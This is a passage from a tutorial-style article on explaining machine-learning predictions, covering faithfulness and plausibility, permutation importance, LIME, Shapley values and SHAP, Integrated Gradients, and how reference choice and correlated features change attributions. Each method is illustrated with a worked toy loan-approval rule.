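# Explaining machine-learning predictions: feature importance, logical constraints and inherently interpretable models

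## What does it mean to explain a prediction?

A machine-learning model takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient has the flu, or whether a photograph shows a wolf. A computer fits the model to past examples, and the result can be accurate even when nobody who works with it, including its builders, can say why it made a particular prediction. Researchers in explainable AI, or interpretable machine learning (many use the two names interchangeably), try to explain such predictions in three main ways. They score how much each input mattered, use logic or constraints to guarantee something about the model's behaviour, or build a model simple enough to read.

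Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of "explanation". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote that a formal definition remained elusive. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the explanation method LIME, used a working definition in which explaining a prediction means presenting text or pictures that show how the parts of the input relate to the output. *Interpretability*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, defines interpretability both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision and as the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. The two can differ. For example, a loan officer who has seen the outcomes of a thousand applications might predict the next one very well without knowing its cause.

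### Models, features and a loan rule

The models discussed here come from supervised learning, which Räz (2024) describes in *ML interpretability*. It starts with a dataset of inputs paired with their recorded outputs. The modeller chooses a type of model whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that bring the model's predictions close to the recorded outputs, and the model succeeds if it also predicts well on cases not used in training. An input usually has several components, called features, such as income, age or the brightness of one pixel. Training produces a fixed function from features to a prediction, and this function is what an explanation has to explain.

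The worked examples use a function small enough to check by hand. A lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: steady income, no past default, and long account history. The lender's rule is to approve applicants who have steady income and at least one of the other two features.

| Steady income | No past default | Long account history | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
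| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | either | either | refuse (four combinations) |

Write *s*, *n* and *h* for steady income, no past default and long history, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule is then

*f*(*s*, *n*, *h*) = *s* × (*n* + *h* − *n* × *h*),

which equals 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The applicant whose approval needs explaining has all three features. Unless an example states otherwise, the features are independent of one another and each holds half the time, so each of the eight combinations covers one applicant in eight, and the lender approves three in eight, or 37.5%. (Nobody trained this rule on data. A training algorithm could well arrive at it, though, and for the purpose of explaining the rule its origin makes no difference.)

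A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all inputs, while a local explanation concerns a single prediction. "Steady income plus one of the other two" is a complete global explanation of the loan rule, but an explanation of why one applicant got the loan can look quite different. Account history matters in the rule as a whole because it decides the outcome for anyone with steady income and a past default. For the applicant with three yeses, though, changing the history alone would not change the outcome. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can be important globally and unimportant near a given case, or the reverse.

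Unlike the loan rule, a black-box model needs an expert to explain it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. A company could open a secret model by publishing it, but publication does little to make a model like ResNet, a widely used image classifier, easier to understand. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture.

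### What people want explanations for

Some people want an explanation to help them predict what the model will do next. Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations partly by this, rating an explanation as more complete the more situations it lets people anticipate. Researchers can test for it by showing someone an input and the explanation, without access to the model, and asking what the model would predict.

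Developers mostly want explanations to help them find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on messages held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to that collection, and its measured accuracy was still high because the held-back messages came from the same collection.

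Explanations are also meant to help people who have to act on a prediction. The LIME paper gives the example of a doctor whose model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can compare this with what she knows about the patient before deciding whether to believe the prediction. Ideally, she will follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, but whether explanations have this effect is an empirical question. The opposite outcome is overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong.

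Finally, people affected by a decision may want to contest it. Molnar's *Goals of Interpretability* gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who needs some account of why the model rejected the application in order to dispute it. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) point out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, that some laws already require lenders and others to give reasons.

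These purposes call for different explanations. A refused applicant with a past default and a short account history wants to know what would change the decision. The lender's developer wants to see the whole rule, including the parts that don't apply to this applicant. A doctor in a hurry may want a one-line explanation.

### Faithful, understandable, true of the world

An explanation can succeed or fail in three separate ways. It is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, whether or not it persuades anyone. It is understandable if its recipient can follow it. It is true of the world if what it implies about, for example, borrowers or patients is correct.

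An explanation can easily be faithful to a model without helping anyone understand it. Gilpin and colleagues observe that anyone with access to a neural network can explain it perfectly by printing every operation and parameter. For ResNet, this would produce ten billion correct lines of arithmetic per picture, which would be no use to a reader.

The reverse failure, a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect the model's reasoning, is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe systems in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations written by people, produces a reason for each of the model's decisions. This training makes the reasons read well, but nothing ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call the quality of being convincing plausibility, and they criticize many papers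 for conflating it with faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model gets them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to reproduce them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the simple model could match the scores by using race even if COMPAS does not. She could not show that COMPAS ignores race, because its formula is secret, but her objection holds either way, since two models can produce matching outputs from different features.

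An explanation can also be readable and faithful to the model but wrong about the world. *Goals of Interpretability* retells the case of a readable model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. This rule was visible in the model's structure, the model did use it, and it matched the hospital records. But it was wrong about the effect of asthma, which is a risk factor. Doctors had treated the asthmatic patients earlier and more aggressively, and the model had no feature for that treatment.

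*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) notes that a true explanation is unfaithful if the model reached the same answer by different reasoning. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" because there is snow in the background, and the explanation cites the animal's muzzle. The muzzle may well be a wolf's, but the classifier never used it. If the explanation were also written in an anatomist's Latin, most readers wouldn't understand it, and it would be true but neither faithful nor understandable. Likewise, the full arithmetic of a network that had learned the asthma rule would be faithful but neither true nor understandable, and a fluent invention about a patient would be understandable but neither true nor faithful.

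Which property matters most depends on the purpose of the explanation. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a bank with a cancer laboratory. A refused borrower needs to know how the bank's model works, including its faults, because that model made the decision. A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a drug response cares much more about the genes than about the model.

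Of the three, faithfulness is the hardest to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge it, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue against measuring whether explanations improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons", but picks random nouns and verbs when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve even though every highlight was false. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

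Rudin argues that an explanation that doesn't completely match a black box must be wrong somewhere. If it did match completely, it would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that an approximation loses information, but conclude only that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Rudin's argument is strong against a simplified model that stands in for the whole black box, but weaker against an explanation that makes a narrower claim. For example, "This applicant would get the loan whatever the account history" is exactly right, even though it leaves out most of the loan rule.

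### Three routes to an explanation

Feature attribution assigns each feature a number for how much it contributed to one prediction. It is usually a post-hoc explanation, computed after training for a model that was not designed to be interpretable. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as dividing the credit or blame for a prediction among the features, always relative to some reference. If the reference for the loan rule is the average applicant, the model's output for the applicant with three yeses is 1, the average output is 0.375, and the method divides the difference of 0.625 among income, default record and history. Methods differ in how they divide it. The best known use Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading the numbers as causes.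 Most methods measure what would happen if someone changed a feature in the real world only under further assumptions, which authors rarely state.

The phrase "logical constraints" covers both guarantees about a finished model and constraints that developers impose during training. An abductive explanation is the first kind. It gives a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. For example, the loan rule approves any applicant with steady income and no past default, whatever the account history, and neither condition is enough without the other. Rudin mentions an example of the second kind, monotonicity, which requires that a prediction never fall (or never rise) when a given feature increases. A lender might insist that a clean record never turn an approval into a refusal. The loan rule happens to satisfy monotonicity for all three features. Such a constraint covers every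 applicant, but it does not explain why the lender approved a particular loan.

The remaining route is to use an inherently interpretable model, whose structure shows how it reaches a prediction. The loan rule is such a model, and so are short decision trees and linear formulas with few terms. Rudin favours this route for high-stakes decisions because the model is then its own explanation. However, a model can be wrongly labelled interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg recall that researchers once took attention mechanisms, the parts of a language network that weight some words above others, to be inherently interpretable, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights were faithful. Molnar's *Methods Overview* would call a model entirely interpretable only if it is a very short tree or a very sparse formula, and perhaps not even then. The same chapter shows that this route can overlap with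 attribution. In a linear formula, a feature's Shapley value is its value multiplied by its coefficient, minus the average of that product over the data, so a person can calculate the attributions directly from the formula.

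## How do feature-attribution methods compute importance?

Unlike a linear formula, the loan rule can't be written as a sum with one term per feature. Steady income alone is not enough to get a loan, and a clean default record helps only applicants who also have steady income. Any split of the credit between the two features therefore depends on a convention. Permutation importance, LIME, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are four widely used methods with different conventions.

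### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when someone shuffles one of its features. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but it works for any model. An analyst first measures the model's error on a set of cases with known outcomes. She then shuffles one column of the data, so that each applicant gets the income answer of a randomly chosen applicant but keeps their own default record, history and outcome. The column holds as many yeses as before, but it no longer carries any information about the applicant. She measures the error again and takes the difference. A single shuffle can come out oddly, so SLDS LMU's *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)*, a set of university lecture slides, averages the difference over *m* shuffles:

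importance of feature *j* = (1/*m*) × Σₖ (error after the *k*-th shuffle of *j* − error before shuffling).

Suppose the loan rule's decisions always match the recorded outcomes, so its error starts at 0. Shuffling income gives half the applicants a different income answer. This changes the decision only for the three quarters of applicants with a clean record or a long history, so the error rises to ½ × ¾ = 0.375. The default record affects the decision only for the quarter of applicants with steady income and a short history, so shuffling it raises the error to ½ × ¼ = 0.125. Shuffling account history also raises the error to 0.125, by the same calculation.

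Some researchers divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance" as the error after switching a feature's values between cases, divided by the original error. A value of 1 means that the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means that the error doubles. The value can also fall below 1, for example when a model treats a feature as a good sign and it is really a bad one. The ratio is undefined for a rule that makes no errors, because the original error is zero. So suppose that one recorded outcome in ten, picked at random, goes against the loan rule. The error is 0.1 before shuffling, 0.4 after shuffling income and 0.2 after shuffling the default record. Income's score is then three times the default record's by subtraction (0.3 against 0.1), but only twice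 as large by division (4 against 2).

The method takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the model. With 100 features and ten shuffles of each, the analyst runs the model over the dataset about a thousand times. But she needs the true outcomes, and the scores describe the model's accuracy over the whole dataset, so an applicant can't learn from a score of 0.375 why she got the loan.

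### LIME

LIME, a method from Ribeiro and colleagues, explains a single prediction by fitting a linear formula to the model's behaviour around that case. It represents the case as a list of parts that can be present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in a picture they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels (super-pixels), which the program greys out to make them absent. The program makes thousands of copies with random parts missing and runs the model on each one. It then fits the formula to the model's outputs, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

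In symbols, LIME chooses the formula *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

where the sum runs over the copies *z*. The weight π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues simply rule out formulas with more than *K* terms. Their program picks *K* features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and then refits the remaining coefficients by ordinary least squares.

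The loan rule has only eight possible inputs, so LIME could use all of them and wouldn't need to sample. If all eight have equal weight, each slope is the average output among inputs with a yes for that feature, minus the average among inputs with a no. For income this is 0.75 − 0 = 0.75. For the default record it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and history gets the same. The fitted formula is

*g* = −0.25 + 0.75*s* + 0.25*n* + 0.25*h*.

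The formula correctly gives 1 for the applicant with three yeses. But the rule refuses an applicant whose only yes is steady income, and the formula gives that applicant 0.5. It gives −0.25 for an applicant with three noes. No formula of this form can match the rule for every applicant.

Equal weights also make the explanation less local than LIME is meant to give. If each changed answer instead divides a copy's weight by four, the slopes around the applicant with three yeses become 0.96, 0.16 and 0.16. They approach 1, 0 and 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks further, because this applicant would lose the loan by losing her income but not by losing either of the other two advantages alone. The importance assigned to her account history therefore depends on σ. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, object that LIME's weights and penalty are only rules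 of thumb.

LIME runs the model once per copy, regardless of the size of the original dataset. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds to explain a prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 copies, and around ten minutes for each prediction of Inception, a large image network. They also describe two ways LIME can fail. First, the chosen parts may be unable to express what the model responds to. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a list of present and absent patches can't show that it relies on the tone. Second, the model may be too nonlinear, even close to the case, for any linear formula to fit. The program can detect this second failure by measuring how well *g* fits the copies, and can report the result along with the attributions.

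### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. When it is used to explain a model's prediction, the features are the team members, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for a given case and the model's average prediction. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with bringing the method to machine learning in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper with its wide adoption.

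To use it, we have to define what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version, uses the model's average output over all cases that share the known features. For the applicant with three yeses, the averages are as follows.

| Known about the applicant | Average output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.375 |
| steady income | 0.75 |
| no past default | 0.5 |
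| long history | 0.5 |
| steady income and no past default | 1 |
| steady income and long history | 1 |
| no past default and long history | 0.5 |
| all three | 1 |

The next step is to reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the average. If income comes first, the average rises from 0.375 to 0.75, so income gets 0.375. If the default record comes next, the average rises to 1, so the record gets 0.25 and history gets 0. The credits depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all six orders.

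| Order of revealing | Income | Default record | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, default, history | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| income, history, default | 0.375 | 0 | 0.25 |
| default, income, history | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| default, history, income | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| history, income, default | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| history, default, income | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| **average** | **0.458** | **0.083** | **0.083** |

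The three averages add up to 0.625, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the population average of 0.375.

The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same features come before feature *i*. Write *v*(*S*) for the average output when the features in the set *S* are known, |*S*| for the number of features in *S*, and *M* for the number of features in all. Then

φᵢ = Σ ( |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ) × ( *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ),

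where the sum runs over every set *S* that doesn't contain *i*. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* in a random order.

Averaging over orders may look arbitrary, but Shapley proved that no other division meets four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey list:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole difference.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same change in every situation get the same credit.
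- Dummy: a feature that never changes anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are each feature's credits.

The proof splits the table of averages into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has a fixed value once every feature in some group is known, and is zero before that. By the dummy property, features outside the group get no share of that value, and by symmetry and efficiency, the features inside it split the value equally. By additivity, a feature's total share is the sum of its shares of the pieces. For the loan applicant, the piece for income alone is 0.375, and the pieces for the default record alone and history alone are 0.125 each. The pieces that pair income with either of the other features are also 0.125 each. The piece for the default record and history together is −0.125, because each makes the other less useful, and the piece for all three features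 is also −0.125. Income's share is 0.375 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.0417 = 0.458, the same as before.

Lundberg and Lee derive the same values from three conditions. The attributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), and missing features must get zero (missingness). The third is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every situation, its attribution must not fall. Popular methods for tree models violate consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict a risk score from fever and cough. Model A gives 80 if the patient has both and 0 otherwise. Model B gives the same score plus 10 whenever there is a cough. An older method, due to Saabas, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average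 prediction at its split. For a patient with both symptoms, cough gets 40 in model A but only 25 in model B, because model B splits on cough first. Cough's Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. The paper also reports the same fault in two common global scores for trees, which count a feature's splits or add up the improvement in fit from them, but not in permutation importance.

They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60-point difference between model A's average of 20 and its output of 80 across the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. This is mild support at best, because an equal split is the easy answer when the two symptoms are interchangeable.

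Shapley's theorem determines the division only once the table of averages is chosen. SHAP's definition averages over cases that share the same values for the known features, while many programs fill in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones. Both approaches give the table above because the loan rule's features are independent, but they give different attributions when features are correlated.

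A single number for each feature also doesn't show how features work together. Lundberg and colleagues define interaction values, which measure how much one feature's contribution changes when another becomes known. For the loan applicant, the default record and history have a total interaction of −0.1875, split equally between them. The interaction is negative because each feature adds less once the other is known to be good.

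#### Avoiding the exponential cost

With *M* features, there are 2 to the power *M* sets to evaluate. Three features give eight rows in the table, twenty give about a million, and thirty give over a billion. Each row is an average over many runs of the model. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features.

The simplest remedy is to sample orders at random and average the credits. In the loan example, the default record's credit in a random order is 0.25 with probability one sixth, 0.125 with probability one third and 0 otherwise, so the average over many orders approaches 0.083. The estimate is unbiased, but halving its typical error requires four times as many orders.

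A program can also get Shapley values out of LIME's regression. Lundberg and Lee prove that it returns them exactly if the penalty is zero, the model's output is averaged over the missing features, and a copy with *k* of its *M* features known has the weight

(*M* − 1) / ( C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*) ),

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features out of *M*. The weight is infinite when nothing or everything is known, which forces the formula to match the average and the actual prediction exactly. With three features, the six remaining rows of the table all have weight 1/3, and the fit gives 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083 again. This method, Kernel SHAP, also has to sample when there are many features, but Lundberg and Lee report that it needs fewer runs of the model than sampling orders does for similar accuracy.

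Tree SHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, is an exact shortcut for decision trees. To compute one row of the table, the program follows the applicant's branch at each split on a known feature. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Suppose only the default record is known and the tree splits on income first. Half the weight goes to the no-income branch and ends at 0. The other half reaches the default split, follows "no default" and ends at 1, so the average is 0.5. Doing this separately for every set of features would still take exponential time, so Tree SHAP sends all the sets down the tree together and tracks, at each node, what proportion of the sets of each size has arrived there. It tracks the sizes because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on them.

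For a model with *M* features and *T* trees, each with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, this cuts the work from the order of *T* × *L* × 2ᴹ to the order of *T* × *L* × *D*². With 100 features and trees of depth 10, it replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. Because Shapley values are additive, the values for a sum of trees are the sums of each tree's values.

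### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Neural networks allow a different approach because the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, is quick to compute. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel of a picture, and it was among the earliest attributions for deep networks. The gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change to a feature, starting from the exact input being explained.

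That can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with a single input,

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*).

The output rises steadily from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is 0 and the only feature gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0. Similarly, if a loan model's score stopped rising with income above some level, a very rich applicant's income would get no credit for her approval under the gradient method.

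Integrated Gradients, the remedy in the same paper, adds up gradients all the way from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*. The attribution of feature *i* is

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where α moves the input along a straight line from the reference (α = 0) to the case (α = 1). In the example, with *x*′ = 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The integral is ½, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

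Attributions from this formula always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This property, called completeness, lets programmers check their approximation, because in practice they replace the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With 20 steps, and counting the gradient at the corner as 0, the total in the example is 0.9 instead of 1. With 200 steps it is 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By comparison, a single Shapley order for a 100-by-100-pixel picture takes 10,000 runs of the model.

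Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the straight line between these points, the first input is always the smaller one, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley values give each input ½, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. They argued for the straight line because, they said, it is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of conditions, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a stated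 class of methods. The method's theoretical basis is therefore reasonably secure if one accepts the restriction to that class.

The usual reference is a black image for image models and, for text models, zeros in place of the numbers that represent each word. Choosing a different reference changes the attributions. One of the 2017 paper's tests used a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. The words "how many" sensibly received credit for predicting a numeric answer, but "charles" received credit for predicting a yes/no answer, evidently because of an accident in the training questions.

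For the transformer networks behind current language models, Sarpong and Commey (2026) name two other methods as standard. Attention rollout multiplies together the layers' attention weights, which set how much each layer draws on earlier positions. Relevance propagation passes the score for the predicted class backwards through the layers, dividing it among each layer's inputs so that the total stays the same. It covers all parts of the network, whereas rollout uses only the attention weights. A network can often produce nearly the same prediction with quite different attention weights.

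Researchers are still changing the path used for images. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show that a bump in a model's output far from the input being explained can alter Integrated Gradients because the straight line crosses it. Their method starts from a broad random spread of inputs and gradually narrows it around the picture. They compared it with seven others on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One test restores the top-ranked pixels to a blurred picture, blurs them in the original, and measures the effect on the score for the target class. With the ResNet-50 network, and pixels ranked by the size of their attribution regardless of sign, plain gradients scored 0.02, Integrated Gradients 0.08 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies, 0.17. When only positive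 attributions counted, Integrated Gradients still scored 0.08, but SmoothGrad fell to 0.02. This reversal shows that a method can be good at finding the pixels that matter but poor at telling which ones count for the label and which count against it. The new method came first or second on every measure, though so far only its inventors have reported this.

### The loan rule's scores compared

Integrated Gradients needs inputs that can vary continuously, but the loan rule's formula *s* × (*n* + *h* − *n* × *h*) also works for fractions. With the population average of ½ for each feature as the reference, the formula's output is 0.375. Integrating from the reference to the applicant with three yeses gives 0.458 for *s* and 0.083 each for *n* and *h*, which are exactly the Shapley values. They match because the features are independent and the formula never multiplies a feature by itself.

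| Method | What the number measures | Income | Default record | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | rise in the error rate | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| LIME, equal weights | slope of the fitted formula | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley values and Integrated Gradients | share of the applicant's 0.625 | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Every method ranks income first and ties the other two features, as it should, because the rule requires income and treats the other two alike. The scores differ in size because the methods measure different changes. LIME's slope compares the predictions for a yes and a no answer on a feature. Permutation importance shuffles the answers among applicants, which leaves half of them with the answer they already had, so its scores are exactly half the slopes.

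A Shapley value starts from an unknown answer, halfway between yes and no. Revealing income first therefore adds 0.375 and revealing the default record first adds 0.125, as in permutation importance. But the Shapley value also counts the orders in which other features come earlier, and this applicant's other features are all good. Income then adds more, 0.5, because it can combine with them. The default record adds 0.25 if only her income is known, but nothing once her long history is known. As a result, income gets 5.5 times as much credit as the default record, compared with three times under permutation importance and LIME.

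The permutation scores also add up to 0.625, but only by coincidence. They describe the whole population, so they would be the same for an applicant with three noes. But her Shapley values would be −0.208 for income and −0.083 for each of the other two features, which add up to −0.375, the difference between her refusal and the average prediction.

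## Why do attributions for the same prediction disagree?

The Shapley values 0.458, 0.083 and 0.083 account for the difference between the output of 1 for the applicant with three yeses and the average output of 0.375. But no applicant has an output of 0.375, because the rule only approves or refuses. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the average may be an outcome nobody would expect, or one that can't occur. Comparing the applicant with someone the lender refused might be more natural, but there are five kinds of refused applicant, and the attributions depend on which one we pick.

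### The choice of reference

If the reference is the applicant with three noes, an unknown feature counts as a "no", and the output stays at 0 until income and one of the other two features are known. Income raises the output to 1 in four of the six orders in which the features can become known, and the default record and history do so in one order each. The Shapley values are therefore 0.667 for income and 0.167 for each of the other two features, and the three values add up to 1. Other references give quite different values.

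| Reference for the applicant with three yeses | Income | Default record | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| average over the population | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| an applicant with three noes | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| an applicant whose only yes is steady income | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| an applicant whose only no is steady income | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When she is compared with a refused applicant who also has steady income, her income explains nothing, because the two don't differ in it. The values for the population are the average of the values for all eight possible reference applicants. Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly proposed reading each such comparison as an answer to "why this output rather than that one?", a question no one can answer without knowing the other output.

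We could also skip the orders and switch off one feature at a time. This gives 1, 0 and 0, the values that LIME approaches in a very small neighbourhood. Each score indicates only whether she would have been refused without that one advantage. The scores needn't add up to a fixed total. For an applicant with steady income, a clean record and a short history, income and the record each get 1, for a total of 2.

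The effect of the reference is easy to overlook in images. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between a pixel and its reference, so a black pixel always gets zero attribution when the reference is black, even if the model recognises crows by their black feathers. Sarpong and Commey say that a black reference is almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image instead. They also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the reference from zero to the mean reversed the sign of most features' attributions. Sarpong and Commey consider this a failure only if a researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the only correct one. That seems right, but it means that readers can learn very little from a heatmap without a stated reference.

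### Correlated features

Even when the reference population is agreed, there are two ways to average over it. Suppose a second lender approves applicants who have steady income and no past default, and ignores account history. In this lender's town, everyone with a clean record has a long account history, and everyone with a past default has a short one. Income is independent of both, and the lender approves one applicant in four.

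Conditional averaging uses only applicants who share the known features. If we know only that an applicant has a long history, we can infer that her record is clean, and the average output rises from 0.25 to 0.5. History therefore gets credit even though the rule doesn't use it. Marginal averaging, also called interventional, copies the unknown answers from a randomly drawn applicant and ignores what the known answers imply about them. Learning the history then doesn't change the average output. For an applicant with three yes answers, the Shapley values are as follows.

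| How the unknown features are filled in | Income | Default record | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| conditional (realistic cases) | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| marginal (independent values) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Researchers disagree about whether a feature the model doesn't use should get credit. According to Kumar and colleagues, Adler and colleagues favour giving it credit because this can expose a proxy, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race in lending decisions. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature that can't affect the output. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between kinds of averaging a catch-22 because each kind has serious problems.

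Conditional averaging requires a separate model of how the features are related, with a distribution for every set of known features. Its results also depend on which features the analyst lists. If she leaves history out of the second lender's data, income and the default record each get an attribution of 0.375. Adding a redundant copy of the record changes none of the lender's decisions, but it raises income's attribution to 0.417 and lowers the record's to 0.167. The record and its copy together get 0.333, less than the record got alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures for a sensitive feature if only one included a harmless-looking feature that duplicates it.

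Frye and colleagues proposed using causal knowledge to settle such cases. If past defaults are known to cause short histories, the program counts only the orders that reveal the default record before the history. History then gets 0, the record gets 0.333, and income keeps its 0.417. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the attributions depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

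Marginal averaging avoids all this, but it runs the model on applicants who can't exist, such as one with a clean record and a short history. This is harmless for the second lender's rule, which ignores history. But consider the original loan rule in the same town. It asks for a clean record or a long history, which here come to the same thing, so it makes the same decision as the second rule for every real applicant. So does a third rule that reads income and history and ignores the default record. Marginal averaging gives these three rules different attributions:

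- original rule: 0.417, 0.167, 0.167
- income and default record: 0.375, 0.375, 0
- income and history: 0.375, 0, 0.375

The differences come entirely from how the rules treat impossible applicants. Conditional averaging gives all three rules the first set of values. The problem is worse with a trained model, because its training data contains no impossible inputs and its output for them may be arbitrary. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is the product of the other two. Replacing that feature independently almost always creates an input unlike anything in the data.

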